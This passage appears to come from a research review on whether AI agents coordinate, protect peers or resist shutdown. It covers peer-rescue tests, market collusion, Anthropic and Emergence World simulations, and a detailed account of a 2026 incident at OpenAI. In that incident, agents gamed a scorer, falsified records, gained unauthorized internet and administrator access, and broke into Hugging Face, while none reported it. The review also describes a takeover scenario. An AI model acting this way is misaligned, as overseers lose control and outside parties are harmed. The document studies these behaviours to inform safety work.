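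Yang arranges the studies in a sequence that begins with single models protecting their own preferences, continues with blackmail under threat of replacement, and ends with peer-preservation. This order is convenient, but models may protect others for reasons other than a wish to survive. If models treat a colleague's dismissal much like a peer's shutdown, their behavior may have little to do with shutdown itself.

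Role-play is harder to test, because almost any behavior could be part of a role. The setup invites it, because an agent discovers that an old partner is about to be deleted and happens to have the means to save it. Some critics quoted by Axios suspect that the models knew they were in a simulation. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, objected to describing the results in terms of human relationships. "The more robust view is that models are just doing weird things," he told *Wired*, adding that researchers should try to understand them better.

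Wallich's caution seems right about motives, but "weird" should not suggest that the models act blindly. The replication used another model to classify the chains of thought. It found that in 99 percent of the runs where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, Kimi had noticed that its action conflicted with its instructions and had given a reason for going ahead. The reason a model writes down may not be what caused its choice, but these runs look much less like confusion than Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts to work out whether a shutdown notice was part of a math puzzle.

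### What uncooperative peers reveal about rivals

The theory about competitors predicts that an agent will protect another only if their goals overlap or the other is useful to it. The peer with a trust score of 2.1 is a poor candidate for protection because, according to the note, it repeatedly kept nearly everything for itself in games. An agent that cared only about its own goals would gain nothing by saving this peer and might get into trouble for disobeying, so it should do its job. The models sometimes saved the peer anyway, which suggests that they were not judging it as a potential competitor.

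The result is weaker evidence on whether agents would want a dangerous rival gone. The peer was selfish in some games but didn't threaten the agent. It wasn't trying to take the agent's computers or its place at the company, and deleting it would have freed nothing the agent could use. By default the two also had the same model name, so an agent might have assumed they shared the same goals, or even the same weights. In Hao and Ho's terms, an agent whose "I" referred to its weights or its model family could have been protecting itself.

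That is why it matters whether agents also protect peers from other families. The follow-up gave Gemini and Claude agents peers with names such as Llama Agent 1 and Alpha Agent 1, whose model family doesn't exist. A better test would make the peer a competitor, for example a new model from another company that would take over the agent's work if it passed the evaluation. An agent that was merely reluctant to cause harm would still grade the competitor fairly or leniently, while one that wanted rivals gone would mark it down.

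### Protection without coordination

These tests examine whether one model will protect a passive peer, which is different from two agents coordinating. Agent 2 did not ask for help, offer anything in return or know that it was in danger, and no plan depended on its actions. Of the four conditions for secret cooperation, the tests provide evidence about motive and, where agents falsified scores, about secrecy. They don't test whether agents could find each other or agree on a plan.

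A tendency to protect others could make coordination easier, though. Agents in the resistance game would have less reason to doubt one another if each expected the other to take risks for it. But each would first need to know that the other had this tendency, and in these experiments only one side had any information.

The concern is more immediate for the many companies that now have one AI agent review another's work. Song warned in a post quoted by Axios that if a monitor won't report failures because it is protecting its peer, "the entire oversight architecture breaks." A lenient reviewer can keep a faulty agent in service even if the two never exchange a message. If the cause is a general reluctance to harm others, the reviewer would be lenient toward human workers too, and replacing it with another company's model might not help. A simpler precaution would be to hide from the reviewer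 whose work it is grading and what will happen if the score is low.

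## Simulations with groups of interacting agents

The peer in the rescue tests was passive. To see whether agents would work out a plan together, researchers let them interact in simulated markets, workplaces and towns. The agents often coordinate without being told to, usually to earn money or finish an assigned task. There is little sign that they aim to survive unless the simulation rewards survival.

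### Firms that divide a market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on language models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which much simpler programs that learned by trial and error did the same without exchanging messages. The paper's own experiment tested ways to stop language models from colluding.

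In one simulated market, two firms make the same two products. A separate agent runs each firm and decides in every round how much of each product to make. The more the firms make of a product, the lower its price. The agents try to maximize profit and can see the last 30 rounds and keep notes, but they can't send each other messages.

Firms in such a market can collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to the competitor. The researchers therefore measured how far one firm dominated each product (concentration, or HHI) and how unevenly each firm split its output between products (specialization, or CV):

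$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2 \qquad\qquad CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here $s_i$ is firm $i$'s share of a product's output, and $\sigma$ and $\mu$ are the standard deviation and average of one firm's output across the two products. Concentration is 0.5 when two firms share a product equally and 1 when one firm makes all of it. The researchers compared both measures with their values for competing firms in equilibrium.

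Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues modeled the market on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which firms often ended up making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If demand is the same as in that experiment, and each firm can make one product for 40 and the other for 50, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their lower-cost product and 27 of the other. Dividing the market 80 to 5 raises concentration from 0.54 to 0.89 and specialization from 0.27 to 0.88. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues would call this severe collusion, because specialization is more than 2.5 times the competitive level. But the two firms together would make 85 units of each product instead of 73, and the price would fall from about 63 to 57.50. "Severe collusion" in this study therefore means that the market is sharply divided, whether or not prices are higher.

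The team ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions: no rules about collusion, a written prohibition in the agents' prompts, and rules that a program enforced with warnings, fines and suspensions. The last three rows of the table give the average score on the team's scale, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
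| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score, GPT-5 Mini running both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, Grok-4 Fast running both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average score, Gemini 2.5 Flash running both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The written prohibition made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement worked much better, but the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, so knowing the rules was usually not enough. The program also looked for some of the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. The improvement may therefore partly reflect firms learning to avoid those patterns, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

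Half of the simulations paired models from two different companies. These pairs colluded about as much as two copies of one model, which is some evidence against Drexler's view that variety makes collusion harder. But Drexler also recommended giving systems different roles, and the two simulated firms had the same role and the same reason to divide the market.

Collusion between firms differs from collusion against the people in charge, since a firm's owner might be delighted if its agent quietly divided a market with a competitor. The runs with a written prohibition are closer to the feared case, because the agents coordinated against explicit instructions. But the prohibition competed with the aim of maximizing profit, much as Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown competed with the aim of finishing math problems. The success of fines may not carry over to shutdowns. A fine matters to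 an agent that is trying to make money, but it gives an agent no reason to accept shutdown if it wants to finish a task or protect a peer.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market in which three to eight agents with the same costs set prices. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but competing sellers with the same costs may also end up charging the same price, so it matters whether that price stays above the competitive level. Watching the channels may not be enough to prevent secret agreements, since models can hide messages to each other in harmless-looking communication, according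 to research that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite.

### Copies that cooperate, and copies that fight

How well agents work together depends a lot on the task. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, built tools for themselves and specialized in different kinds. But when groups of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game, the results were consistently bad. Agents running on two older models often produced conflicting work and then abandoned it, while some newer models avoided conflict by hardly sharing any work.

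Anthropic also had groups of four agents make a decision that required them to pool facts, each known to only one agent. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17 to 36 percent, although a single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. Agents planning to prevent a shutdown would probably need this skill, because each might know only part of what the managers intended and how the managers monitored the system.

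Copies also make the same choices without trying to. In one early run of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of the code the same name. This similarity doesn't always help them cooperate. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy, but they also all defected at the same time, which reduced their own rewards. Hofstadter had hoped that players who reasoned alike would all cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

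In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Only one version could be in service, so each agent's success undid the others' work. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's programs and disguised some of what they were doing. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.

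This simulation tests the theory about rivals better than the rescue tests do, because even the uncooperative peer in those tests posed no threat. The agents shared the same weights but attacked each other because their tasks were incompatible, as the theory predicts. There was some reluctance to harm peers, but not enough to prevent the attacks. An agent running on Claude Mythos Preview considered taking away the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues." However, the agents were defending their assignments, and nothing suggests that they cared whether they kept running afterward.

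Many of the conflicts ended peacefully. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, and 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force and then restored the others' access. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a resolution. In many of the truces, the agents apologized, removed their harmful programs and asked a human to step in. They reported the conflict to the people in charge instead of cooperating to hide it.

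### A town where agents need energy

Emergence AI, which builds agent systems for businesses according to Tech Monitor, created a simulated town in which agents can die. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of the town, each with ten agents that lived there for up to 15 days. The agents could talk, work, keep diaries, vote on proposals and use more than 120 tools. They had to earn energy to stay alive, and an agent could also die if enough others voted to remove it. Written rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

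Each of four towns used a different model for all its agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four models. The table shows the number of survivors and the crimes that Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* reports.

| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None, after about 4 days | 183 |
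| GPT-5-mini | None, within 7 days | 2 |

The results don't fit well with the title of Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, which presents survival as the reason for the crimes. All ten agents survived both in the town with no crime and in the town with the most. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they didn't do what was needed to stay alive, whereas agents with a strong drive to survive would presumably have looked for energy.

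One agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal after its relationships and the town's government had broken down. It called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence." That sounds like a character in a novel, and neither Mira's vote nor the thefts is good evidence that agents generally wish to die or to live.

After several deaths, the agents in the mixed town approved a proposal to create another agent. They wrote a welcome plan and published a letter to it, arguing that a fourth member would make the group more reliable. The new agent never appeared. The group had rejected or abandoned earlier proposals of this kind, so their attitude probably depended on how much they needed help.

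The Claude agents in the mixed town stole and intimidated others, while those in the all-Claude town committed no crimes. Emergence AI suggests that agents can pick up unsafe behavior from their neighbors. If so, a model that accepts shutdown when tested alone might behave differently in a group where others resist. But the agents may also have been reacting to neighbors who robbed them, and the company says its findings are not causal claims about the models.

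Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report one representative run of each. They say that the numbers varied but the general pattern did not. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, an outside team, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), rebuilt the town from material that Emergence AI had released. They ran it 79 times with every agent using a Grok model, and the results varied widely between runs with identical rules. In one of their four studies, a single agent, following its prompt, committed between 86 and 100 percent of the crimes. A town's crime total may therefore largely reflect the character that the designers wrote for one resident.

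Punishment did not change that agent's behavior. Half of the time, a punished agent committed its next crime within about one simulated hour. Fines were much more effective in the market experiment, perhaps because those agents were trying to make money and a fine directly reduced their earnings. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that blocking harmful actions in advance is better, but they have an interest in that conclusion because they designed the blocking system.

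Emergence AI later ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Angelo (2026) reports in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* that the agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. Getting around restrictions together is closer to collusion against the people in charge than price-fixing is, because those people set the restrictions. It could matter in a shutdown if the operator relied on similar restrictions to keep agents from interfering. But agents can have many reasons other than survival to get around a restriction.

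### Two agents and not enough energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, designed a harsher test. Their agents lived on a grid, where every step used energy and agents died when their energy ran out. In one experiment, two agents began next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources on the grid. They could share their energy, talk, or attack and take the other's energy.

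GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. These figures are less precise than they look, because the reported averages and spreads are consistent with only six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of its six trials.

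The researchers emphasize that they never told the agents to survive. But they did tell them in the prompt that they would die without energy and that they could "attack and kill" others to get it. That wording strongly suggests what kind of story this is, even if it doesn't specify the plot. The researchers saw similar behavior with milder wording, although every version included the word "attack".

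Adding a sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 percent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks may therefore have come from a genuine survival instinct, because an agent that was merely playing to win should have attacked in the game too. But the same sentence made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and there were few trials, so the sentence may simply have changed what behavior seemed appropriate.

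In a second experiment, the researchers told a single agent to collect a treasure. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always obeyed. When the agent had to cross poison, compliance fell to 33 percent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still obeyed every time. Turning back may not mean that an agent valued survival more than the task. The prompt warned that an agent would die soon after stepping on the poison, so it might have expected to die before reaching the treasure.

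### From a simulated death to a real shutdown

On the grid and in the town, an agent has to stay alive to do almost anything else. Bostrom's argument implies that a capable agent will look for energy there even if it doesn't value its own survival, so this behavior may show only that it understood the rules. A real agent usually doesn't need to keep running once its task is done. Its instructions also don't normally list ways to avoid death, whereas the prompt for the grid did.

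The market results are more relevant as evidence of the ability to coordinate, since those agents had to find a way to do it without messages. But they had many rounds in which each could try something, see how the other responded and adjust, and repeated games generally make cooperation easier. Agents trying to prevent a shutdown might get only one attempt, and a failed first move could alert their managers.

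The last study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues is more relevant because it gave agents an authority they could resist. The researchers divided the agents among three organizations and let one of these run the system that judged crimes. When that organization cheated, the system let the organization's agents commit 71 crimes. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of their false accusations against innocent agents.

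The agents of the other two organizations had a common grievance, could talk to one another and could propose removing the cheating organization's agents. Yet they never proposed this or retaliated, and just kept filing complaints. They may not have realized that the system was rigged, and their own survival was not directly at stake. In a real shutdown, agents that had not been told about it would likewise have to notice the threat before they could organize against it.

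## The OpenAI agents that organized in secret in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI found one another and divided up work, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone. Unlike the agents in the simulations, they had no communication channel set up by an experimenter. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack that broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the best evidence so far that agents can coordinate secretly on a large scale, but it gives much less reason to think they would do so to avoid being shut down.

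OpenAI published a detailed technical report on August 26 and summarized it in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three researchers who had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, published their own detailed account the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main source for what the agents were thinking.

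### Impossible tasks and a check that did not exist

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they needed. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses for customers, because they would have hidden what the models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

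Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its programs cannot be attacked through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared hopeless. They joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

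Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of each run to confirm that the agent had used the intended weakness. The agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. According to OpenAI, this did not improve their scores.

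Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find the flag in the record and disqualify them. They wanted to make a cheated result look legitimate and to erase the evidence. Groups of agents tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, alter the records and interfere with the scoring. They turned to Hugging Face mainly because they hoped data stored there would show how the scorer worked.

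### From one note to a message board

The first known note dates from May 12. An agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a request on an internal server that supplied agents with software, in case another agent had the file. Its written reasoning shows it didn't expect an answer. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. The table combines the two accounts of what happened next.

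| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, a team at OpenAI sees one using the message board. |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator access to the software server. OpenAI staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym run that is using the server as a message board, and advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 4–6 | Heavy activity by agents makes the server fail. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the board. |
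| July 7–8 | OpenAI restarts its tests. Agents regain internet access and set up new boards. |
| July 10–11 | Agents obtain Hugging Face users' credentials and break into the company's systems. |
| July 12 | Many agents stop running at the same moment. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the agents that remain. |
| July 19 | Agents running on a different OpenAI model regain administrator access. An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs. |
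| July 20–21 | OpenAI blocks new ExploitGym runs, connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face and makes this public. |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its close relatives and locks away their weights. |

Wiping the board deleted the messages, but the agents still had the same reasons to leave them. The research model had also done part of its training while the first board existed, so its weights may have retained some of what it learned there. Agents were exchanging messages again by the afternoon of July 8, the day after the tests restarted. About five hours later, another agent set up what became the main board without knowing that the earlier one existed. It had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

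This resembles the wiki experiment by Tan and colleagues. Similar agents with similar problems came up with the same idea independently, and once one of them had left visible traces, others followed. Blocking one channel did not stop the agents from finding another, because they shared a habit of looking for channels.

### How the agents worked together

Each run had a budget that limited how much computing the agent could use before it had to finish. About ten hours after the main board began, its founder met a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The founder gave the newcomer its notes so that it could continue the research. The newcomer then organized much of the work on fooling the scorer, although other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the newcomer sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, and 9 out of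 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

The agents developed rules as they went along. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to keep others from interfering with shared equipment. They also set up personal mailboxes, an idea at least two agents seem to have had independently. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically so readers could check who wrote them.

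The results were uneven. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Several used very little evidence to predict when their virtual computers would next reset, and were wrong. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much merely distracted them. But they think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

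Agents joined the attack largely by following others. Among 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours, participation rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent after one of them showed that a way into Hugging Face worked. In the resistance game, an agent has to guess whether the others will join, but these agents could see that others already had. Nobody offered a reward for reporting the group, and few agents seem to have considered the chance of being caught. Agents facing a shutdown would have had more to worry about, because any one of them could have exposed the plan before the rest committed themselves.

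Nearly all of the participants also ran on the same model, which is when Drexler expects collusion to be easiest. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 on the board were a small minority. It isn't clear how many of the others found the board and ignored it, and how many never found it.

### What the agents wanted

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had a model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could list several reasons for each agent.

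| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

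The model classified understanding the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main reason for about 30. The table doesn't list a wish to keep running. The model drew its categories from the agents' own reasoning, so such a wish would probably appear in the table if many agents had expressed one. However, the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely, and written reasoning can be incomplete.

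The figure of 21 probably understates how willing agents were to help one another, since it covers only their reasons for joining one attack. On the board as a whole, agents usually shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. They rarely traded favors explicitly, and the investigators did not notice agents exploiting others' work while contributing nothing. But the help was usually information that might let another agent pass its test, whereas the models in the rescue tests protected another agent from shutdown.

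Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things." Some later evidence fits his impression. One agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, though it kept using its stolen access. But the transcripts show that agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

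In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first obeyed. These agents had some scruples and were willing to accept a prohibition from each other, though not from OpenAI.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that carried them out, so organizers looked for volunteers, particularly agents that were poisoned or had little budget left. In one exchange, an agent got permission for an experiment on condition that it accept "permadeath." The experiment would have disabled the program the agent was supposed to attack. If the experiment failed, the agent could keep running but would have almost no chance of passing.

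Other agents did risk ending their own runs. One volunteered for a test that could permanently crash its virtual computer and promised to report the result. It never reported back, and its transcript stops right after the test. Within minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat it. On the evening of July 9, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, apparently after trying a different experiment on themselves, although the investigators did not confirm the cause.

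One agent was asked to end its run early even though it still had a very large budget. It hesitated, since this would end any chance of success, but then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent can reach this conclusion without much concern for others. Suppose a poisoned agent has a 5 percent chance of passing, and an experiment would end that chance but make each of 300 other agents 1 percentage point more likely to pass. On average, the group would lose 0.05 of a pass and gain 3, so the agent should agree if it values a peer's success more than one-sixtieth as much as its own.

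Agents with more to lose were more cautious. The agent that first proposed gathering information on the scorer this way prepared to try it, but cancelled minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

The clearest case of reluctance involved an agent that had promised to carry out an experiment and then tried to postpone it for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the reluctant agent was already poisoned and that the results could save hundreds. In its reasoning, the reluctant agent described a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but concluded that fairness and the benefit to others favored going ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it went ahead. Its reasoning doesn't show whether it valued the remaining budget only as a chance to pass the test or cared about running for longer.

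These cases are evidence against the agents having a strong general wish to keep running. If most of them had wanted that above all, recruiters should have had great difficulty finding volunteers. But the cases are less reassuring about coordination, because an agent that gives up its own run for a group is harder to deter than a selfish one. Threatening it with deletion may have little effect.

Handing over work had a similar result. The board's founder made itself easier to replace when it passed its notes to an agent with a larger budget. If the reasoning about short-lived agents is right, this should also have reduced any motive it had to resist shutdown, because the research could continue without it.

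### Who knew

None of the agents told OpenAI what was happening. Wijk and colleagues searched all of the agents' roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting people. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) lists this among the strangest findings. Drexler's argument that one honest system can expose a conspiracy is not very reassuring if more than a thousand agents can report one and none does.

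The agents that didn't report the attack had a partial excuse, because they were in an automated test with no user to talk to. At least one noted this when it considered whether to report a security breach. Another decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Some raised their concerns on the message board, as if that were the proper way to report them. But agents that saw no way to reach a person didn't look for one, even though they searched persistently for ways into other people's computers. More of them might have reported the attack if OpenAI had given them an obvious way to do it.

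The agents put far more effort into misleading the scorer. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, an agent falsified the record of what happened when it ran a command. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their records. Wherever they explained why, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader.

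The distinction matters for understanding the agents' motives, but less for safety, since people investigating an incident rely on the same records. A technique an agent invents to pass a test could also hide an attack from its developers. The investigators found no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier parts of the real transcripts, though they couldn't rule it out.

Agents also reasoned frequently about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. The strongest examples of the latter involved Hugging Face. For instance, some agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes. But the agents showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, many of which described the cheating plainly. This suggests they weren't worried about human investigators.

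Some people knew about parts of the agents' activity. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw message board activity in late May and that its responders saw it again on June 27. The leaders who handled the server failure in early July did not realize that the board existed or why it mattered. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and announced it on July 16, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible. The activity stayed covert largely because those who saw part of it did not recognize how serious it was, and nobody told the people who could have stopped it.

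### Did any agent resist being shut down?

The agents might have resisted three events: the mass exit on July 12, the loss of access on July 13 and OpenAI's closure of the runs a week later. Neither account describes an agent trying to prevent any of them. How much this shows depends on whether the agents knew about the events in advance and whether anyone looked for resistance.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs, because they saw no agents discussing a moment when many budgets would run out. If so, the agents had no warning and no chance to resist, so the event doesn't test whether they would have. It does show that the group was fragile.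 The attack on Hugging Face lost momentum after its coordinators disappeared, although some agents carried on and others later took over parts of the organizing.

On July 13, Hugging Face revoked the credentials that the remaining agents were using. One agent noticed that a credential had expired, considered getting another and decided to wait. A second guessed that the service was down for maintenance or overloaded. A third told the board that this line of work was dead. They responded as if they had met a technical obstacle. They had lost access to another company's computers, but their own runs at OpenAI continued.

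The closest thing to a real shutdown came on July 19. By then, agents running on an internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra had gained control of a research cluster, a group of OpenAI's computers. They had also obtained 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, so the agents had about five and a half hours when they could have tried to protect themselves.

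OpenAI does not report that the agents worked together to avoid being shut down. Its timeline shows an agent taking over parts of its test environment and capturing a flag at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began. Even with control of a research cluster, that agent was apparently still working on its assigned problem. The timeline also records that resources created by agents were cleaned up at 17:11, but not who did this or why. It includes none of the agents' reasoning from that day, so readers cannot tell whether any of them knew that people were responding.

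### Keeping access and keeping oneself running

The agents did try to make some of their access and files last. In June, for example, they created administrator accounts that would remain on the software server after the agent that created them had finished. During the attack on Hugging Face, they left a program on the company's machines that kept checking for new commands. Some pairs of agents also arranged to maintain each other's files. If one agent crashed or reached the end of its run, the other's automatic process would restore any missing files.

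That last arrangement comes closest in either account to a foothold that restarts itself, but it restored a file, not an agent. Neither account describes an agent coming back after somebody had stopped it, copying its own weights, or starting another instance of itself outside the tests. OpenAI had launched all of the agents, though their communication and access were unauthorized.

Lasting access to a system is different from self-preservation. An employee who hides a spare key to the office can get back in later, as can anyone else who finds it, but the key won't stop the employee from being fired. The July 19 break-in worked in roughly this way. The agents involved found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI notes that they therefore didn't need to keep a program permanently installed on the system. The access lasted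 whether or not any of the original agents wanted to survive.

Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) describes the agents as handing off their efforts to two later generations. This fairly describes what the board's founder did for its successor, but it is an overstatement if it means that the agents of early July planned for the July 19 break-in. OpenAI reports only that the later agents recovered what the earlier ones had left behind.

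The agents' response to resets reveals more about what they wanted to preserve. Their virtual computers occasionally reset, which erased the latest part of a transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. Investigators traced two messages to an agent that later found them on the board and didn't remember sending them. Agents saved copies of their notes on the board so that a reset would not destroy their work. But some poisoned agents deliberately tried to trigger a reset, because it might erase the evidence that they had seen the flag. They were willing to lose part of their memory if it helped them pass. An agent that cared more about preserving its running instance than about its task would have had reason to avoid this.

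### What the investigators could not see

The lack of reported resistance to shutdown would be stronger evidence that none occurred if someone had searched for it. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve systematic searches of the transcripts for behavior such as deceiving people, helping peers and tampering with records, but none was designed to find agents trying to avoid shutdown. The investigators also asked more open questions about motives, which might have turned up examples, but they could easily have missed a rare case.

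OpenAI defined the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the outsiders read came from the last week of that period. They did not examine the training runs in May or the events of July 19. Outsiders therefore have the least evidence about the period when agents had the most control over OpenAI's own systems and when people did shut them down.

Within those dates, the transcripts cover a little more than 90 percent of the activity on the main board, but some lack their final part, where an agent's reaction to being stopped would appear. The investigators did not examine the ends of the transcripts from the July 12 exit to confirm that the agents had stopped suddenly. They also had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they could not rerun the situation with a warning added. OpenAI removed some details to protect its intellectual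 property and limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning the investigators could print, although they say that any important removals are marked.

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and an early search for deception missed the faked records entirely. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious.

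Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they admit that they might not have noticed if it had. A reader sympathetic to the agents could bias the findings by understating how deceptive they were, and also by making their cooperation seem more impressive than it was. The basic facts are better supported, since the message board survives and OpenAI and Hugging Face each have records of the intrusion.

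### Halfway to a takeover, or an outlier?

Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, by a route that begins with agents taking control of an AI company. Cotra was comparing it with the reward hacking that researchers had publicly documented six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent.

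In Cotra's scenario, agents first establish a hidden deployment inside the company. They draw newer and more capable models into it and weaken the security systems that might expose it. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls how future models are built. Cotra expects that agents will probably be capable of the first step within about six months of the incident, but this is not a prediction of a takeover by then.

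OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. In its blog post, the company describes the events as a warning shot for the world, but it emphasizes that agents in ordinary use have safeguards that these agents lacked. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers could reduce the tendency to break into systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

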